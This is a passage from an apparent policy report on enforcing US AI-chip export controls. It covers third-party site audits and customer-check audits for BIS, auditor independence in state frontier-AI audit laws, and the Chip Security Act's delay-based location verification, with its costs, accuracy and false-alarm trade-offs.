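BIS could make the audit a condition of a licence, or it could create a licence exception for buyers that have an auditor. An exception would save more work, but BIS would lose the chance to examine the buyer before the chips shipped. A licence condition seems safer when the buyer is new or little known.

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They estimate that this would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. For each million chips, inspectors would make 840 visits a year, roughly half the number of end-use checks BIS makes worldwide for goods of every kind. Aarne and Grunewald put that number at about 1,500 a year, and BIS reported 1,840 for fiscal 2025.

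That is about $3,000 a visit, which seems low if an engineer has to travel abroad and switch on servers. But even at $15,000 a visit, the audits would cost only about 0.025% of the purchase price in total.

The 95% figure is an average over chips, and most chips may be at large sites. If auditors visit sites in proportion to the number of chips there, a site with 7,100 chips has a 95% chance of at least one visit in six months, a site with 4,000 has an 81% chance, and a site with 500 has a 19% chance. Smugglers could keep their chips at small sites, so auditors should make extra visits to risky buyers, such as a company that is a few months old and has no other business.

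The main weakness is that the importer hires the auditor. An importer that plans to resell its chips will look for a lenient firm, as Gujarat's factories apparently did. Accreditation keeps out incompetent firms but doesn't remove the incentive to please a client. Aarne and Grunewald rely on BIS's penalties to counter this, but BIS can impose them only if it discovers a poor audit. Because the audits are cheap, BIS could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a fund that importers are required to pay into, without adding much to the price of a chip.

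Commerce has used outside auditors before. Companies that use a restricted file of death records must accept scheduled and unscheduled audits by the department's National Technical Information Service or, at its request, by an accredited body, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1110.201* (2025). BIS has also ordered audits in settlements. In a 2013 settlement described by National Law Review, it suspended a company's fine on condition that the company hire an unaffiliated auditor. The company could lose its export privileges for a year if it did not send BIS the results within 15 months. These settlement audits came after a violation, unlike those in the new proposal.

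### Audits of customer checks

A congressional subcommittee found that some large chip makers do not audit all their distributors every year, and that some have no routine audits at all, according to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025).

Another kind of audit would examine whether the exporter did a proper KYC check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS set a threshold, such as a number of chips bought in a year. For each customer above it, the exporter would upload a standard report from an accredited auditor or an accredited company that runs screening software. The report would cover the customer's owners, sites and intended use of the chips, and how the exporter resolved any red flags.

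BIS's computers would then compare the reports with licences and shipping records. If the shipping records showed that a customer had passed the trigger but there was no report on it, BIS would ask the exporter why. Otherwise, an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not mentioning the customer. BIS staff would read the high-risk reports and decide what to do next. The two researchers rate the method "medium" because a sophisticated buyer can still evade it.

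A KYC audit can show that the seller asked the right questions without showing that the answers were true. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to export audits, because an end-use certificate contains only what the buyer says about itself. In the Super Micro case, an auditor who found the allegedly false leases in the file might have concluded that the compliance staff had done their job, and would have had to call the landlord to discover any deception.

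### Comparing the designs

None of the American schemes combines independent assignment, independent payment and back-checks, as the Gujarat trial did.

| Scheme | Independent assignment | Independent payment | Repeat measurement of a sample | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Lacks: developer chooses | Lacks: developer pays, but not by result | Lacks | Lacks: no specific penalty for the auditor |
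| California SB 813 | Lacks: hiring is voluntary | Lacks: client may pay market rates, but not by result | Left to later rules | Suspension, under rules still to come |
| California AB 1405 | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks, though the state can investigate complaints | Has: removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| Export auditors | Lacks: importer hires | Lacks | Left to later rules | Partly: BIS can penalise failure to follow the audit plan |
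| Audits of customer checks | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Left to later rules; BIS reviews high-risk reports | Left to later rules |

Repeat measurement seems the most urgent addition, because penalties have little effect if nobody can tell which reports are false. Illinois could add it without changing who chooses the auditor. Assigning auditors would be harder at first, since developers will want to vet anyone who sees their most sensitive files. The state could let a developer reject a candidate for a stated security reason, and the state would then pick another at random.

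### Are there enough auditors?

MultiState estimates that the AI safety community has about a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois will need by 2028. But there will be few audits. BIS expected its abandoned compute-reporting rule, which had a similar threshold, to cover at most 15 companies. If that many qualify in Illinois and each audit takes four specialists three months, 15 full-time specialists could do all the audits in a year.

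Finding 15 independent specialists may still be difficult. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and may own shares or hope to return. The Illinois Act allows an accounting firm to lead the audit and hire a few specialists for the technical questions. But if only three or four firms enter the market, random assignment will be less effective, as with chip-testing laboratories.

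The shortage of auditors should be less serious for chip exports. An inspector needs to know how to recognise a replica, switch on a server and read its identity, but does not have to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Testing companies could train existing staff to do this. Inspectors with access to many countries may be harder to find than people with the technical skill.

### Can BIS or a state judge the auditors?

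An agency that lacks the staff to inspect companies may also be unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one. BIS's record gives some grounds for this worry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's inspector general as saying that BIS had no programme to assess whether companies' internal processes were effective. BIS managers also failed to notice that their own end-use checks were overdue.

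Supervising auditors takes less work than doing the audits, because the agency can test a sample of their results. BIS could, for example, ask a data-centre owner to move 5% of its chips elsewhere before an audit without telling the auditor. An auditor who sampled 59 serial numbers should find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. A careful auditor would fail two such tests in a row only about once in 400 tries. BIS would need only a few people who understood servers to run this test.

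Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 to run it. If BIS repeated one visit in five itself, it would also need travelling officers to make 168 visits a year for every million chips. At the current pace of about 135 checks per officer, one or two officers per million chips might be enough, or perhaps three if they tested the equipment properly. BIS could assign two or three of the engineers it wants to hire as expert witnesses to write the tests and judge disputed results.

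Audits of AI developers are harder to repeat because specialists disagree about how to measure many of the risks. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. They should agree on narrower facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test before releasing a model and whether the responsible manager saw the result. A second auditor could check those facts from dated records.

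Illinois might need about five people to check the audits of 15 developers. If an engineer took four weeks to read each developer's report and question its auditor, and 12 weeks to repeat each of three audits a year, the work would take 96 weeks a year. Two or three engineers could do that, with a lawyer and a manager. The Senate's version of the bill would have charged developers for the cost of administering the Act, so the state might not have to pay these staff itself. Illinois would also need a clear right to see unredacted reports and send in a second auditor.

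California's Government Operations Agency estimated a higher cost, $5 million to $10 million a year, for an earlier version of the auditor register, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That register would have covered a much wider group of auditors than the few who can assess frontier models. If the agency spends most of the money on processing registrations, it may have a full list of auditors without having checked any of their work.

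## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have location checks, site inspections or some equivalent. A chip on a network can give evidence of its location every hour, while an auditor might visit a data centre once or twice a year.

### What the bill requires

Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsor the bill in the House. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House's defence bill in June, covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers containing them. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any chip inside the United States. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so chips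 already installed abroad would not need a check until someone sold or moved them.

Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every such chip, and it could accept several kinds. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. Another is a periodic statement by a company that it can account for all its chips. The company would have to be American or one that Commerce considers reliable, and an American company would also have to certify that it controls the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal. A third has the chip respond to signals from a trusted server. Commerce could also approve another method that gives "significant confidence".

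Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a signed statement from a large American cloud company but demand location signals and inspections from a new reseller in Malaysia. How much the Act improves on paper checks depends mainly on which methods Commerce chooses, because a signed statement is another document from a company with an interest in the answer.

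The amendment does not settle who must report a suspected move. Under it, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Earlier versions of the bill were stricter, as shown by the 2025 text (U.S. Congress, 2025) and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that compares the 2025 bill with the version a House committee passed in March 2026.

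| | 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Several, including inspections and signals | Several, including inspections, company statements and signals |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion | The final rule must include a reporting duty | The final rule may include a reporting duty |
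| Better mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but gives no evidence. The semiconductor industry did oppose the bill, though Congress may also have wanted to give Commerce time to consult.

The amendment would let BIS verify where a chip is and who owns it, keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips. BIS would not have to use any of these powers or act on the reports it receives. Commerce could also waive the Act's requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign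 chips. It would have to send Congress its figures 30 days before any waiver.

According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the Senate's defence bill already included the Chip Security Act in November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the act. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to include it in the final package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the text had changed little. The leaders had not yet released the package, and both chambers still have to pass it. The package would also contain the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.

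### How a reply limits the distance

Delay-based location verification would need the fewest inspectors of any method. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to that chip and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has spent at most half that time travelling in each direction, so the distance d in kilometres must satisfy

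d ≤ 200 × t / 2

A reply after 8 ms means the chip is within 800 km of the server. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so if the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China.

The result is only a maximum distance. The chip may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip's own computer add delay. A slow reply therefore does not prove that a chip has moved. If congestion lengthens the round trip to 30 ms, the maximum rises to 3,000 km and the check is inconclusive.

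Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers are 1,000 km apart and each receives a reply in 6 ms. The chip must be within 600 km of both, which leaves a lens-shaped area about 660 km long and 200 km wide. This is 8% of the area that either server could establish alone. A third server off to one side could narrow the area further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods for calculating the most likely position from such measurements.

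Locating chips near a border requires much greater accuracy. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server in the city would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.5 ms to rule out China, including every delay in the network and the chip. Putting the server 200 km further south would not help, because the limit would rise to 3.5 ms but the signal would take 2 ms of that to reach Hanoi and return.

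Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, because it works only when a chip is running on a network. It could not locate the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong or the unopened boxes at Megaspeed's data centre. BIS could partly fill this gap by recording when each chip should come online and asking about those that don't, but an owner may have a good reason for leaving chips in a warehouse.

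A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases. The Act would therefore do little to enforce the November rule on remote access, which depends on who rents the chips and how many they use.

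### Tests, accuracy and cost

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. They also say Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays between chips and Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. No one appears to have published results from a large number of chips in ordinary data centres, which would be the best evidence of how often a chip replies too slowly even though it is where its owner says it is.

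The accuracy of a location check depends heavily on the type of connection. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated location checks over mobile networks. On an ordinary 5G connection, replies from chips that had not moved took about 27 to 57 ms. A 57 ms reply shows only that a chip is within 5,700 km, which is too imprecise to tell which side of most borders it is on. With a low-latency service, 99.9% of replies arrived within 5.72 ms, which limits the distance to about 570 km. That design requires a radio built into the chip's package and a private mobile cell at each site. The simulated cell also served only one device, whereas a real site might have thousands of chips.

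Cost seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a larger IAPS estimate for the landmark network, which would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips that sell for about $30,000 each, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year.

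Site inspections might be just as cheap at first. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that they would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips. But auditing ten million chips would cost about ten times as much, while the same landmark servers could probably check them all.

The most thorough recent assessment may be *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026. According to Infobae, it found that signals from the chip were the cheapest option. Rajaraman and colleagues report that it judged these signals and physical inspections to be the most feasible combination. That pairing makes sense because inspectors can examine chips in storage and signals can cover the months between visits.

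In December 2025, Nvidia announced a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers can install to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

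In the week of Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the software. Eastland reports that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits. Commerce would still have to decide whether the software satisfied the Act, and would need to know how it establishes a chip's location and who can see the results.

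### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

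Foster wants the bill to pass and his account is unconfirmed, but Nvidia's products support his account. If Nvidia can require customers to run location software, it probably can't consider the basic idea infeasible. The association may still have been right that nobody had tested such a system at scale. Its objection matters less now that inspections or company statements could satisfy the Act.

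Nvidia has mostly argued in public that location checks are not needed. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in early October that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had. This claim is hard to assess without checks on where the chips are. The chips allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case would be a small share of Nvidia's sales but enough for a large cluster.

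Transformer reports that some critics also thought the original deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary encryption key. The June amendment largely avoids this problem because it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. If a server checks a million chips every hour and rejects the slowest 0.1% of honest replies, it will reject about 24,000 a day. Rajaraman and colleagues suggest flagging a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, that would produce roughly one false alarm per million chips every six weeks. But a cut cable or faulty software update could make every chip at a site fail together, so BIS would need a way to recognise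 ordinary breakdowns.

The consequences of an error depend on how the system responds. In the same simulation, a rule that permanently disabled a chip after one failed check shut down 11 of 20 compliant chips within 1,000 checks. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before connecting. A mistaken refusal could then interrupt an honest customer's work.

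The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the mechanisms could themselves introduce security weaknesses. A flaw in the software that answers the server might affect a whole generation of chips, and a central record of chip locations would interest foreign intelligence services. The amendment requires Commerce to study whether later mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

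The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replied to fears of surveillance that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but it was describing an earlier text. Under the June amendment, BIS could keep its own record of every chip's location and user, so foreign customers have more reason to ask what the US government will see. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Some buyers might prefer Chinese chips if they feared surveillance, while others might accept location checks in return for easier access. Under the amendment, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with location checks.

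### What BIS could do with the alarms

Location checks would help BIS decide where to send its few officers.

Suppose there are 500 foreign data centres with American AI chips, and five of them have sent chips to China. If BIS visits 100 sites at random, it will reach one of the five on average. If location checks flag 100 sites, including four of the five, visiting the flagged sites will reach all four, and the other 96 visits will find nothing wrong. At the present pace, 100 visits would take most of one officer's year, or more if they involved switching on servers.

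BIS could avoid some of those visits by first asking the operator for an explanation, which it should then confirm with someone else. If an operator blames a broken cable, for instance, the network company can say whether there was a fault that day. BIS should still visit a few sites where every chip replies normally, because visits could reveal problems that the signals miss.

Who runs the landmark servers will affect how far BIS can trust the results. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers would set up the landmarks and record the replies. Nvidia would then hold the main evidence about its own customers, and BIS would depend on the company as it did in the Megaspeed investigation. BIS could keep evidence out of an interested party's hands, as China did with its air monitors, by running some landmarks itself or paying an independent company to run them, and comparing the results with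 Nvidia's.

Alarms will deter diversion only if BIS acts on them. Suppose a diversion has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, and BIS proves the violation whenever it follows up an alarm. If BIS follows up every alarm, a fine slightly larger than the gain makes diversion unprofitable. If it follows up only one in ten, the fine must exceed 19 times the gain.

BIS has struggled to act in time on the results of its existing end-use checks. Commerce could use the Act's final rule to set deadlines, such as seven days for an operator to explain an alarm and 30 days for BIS to accept the explanation, arrange a visit or open an investigation. BIS's planned case system would need to track those deadlines automatically, and the bureau would need enough officers to meet them.
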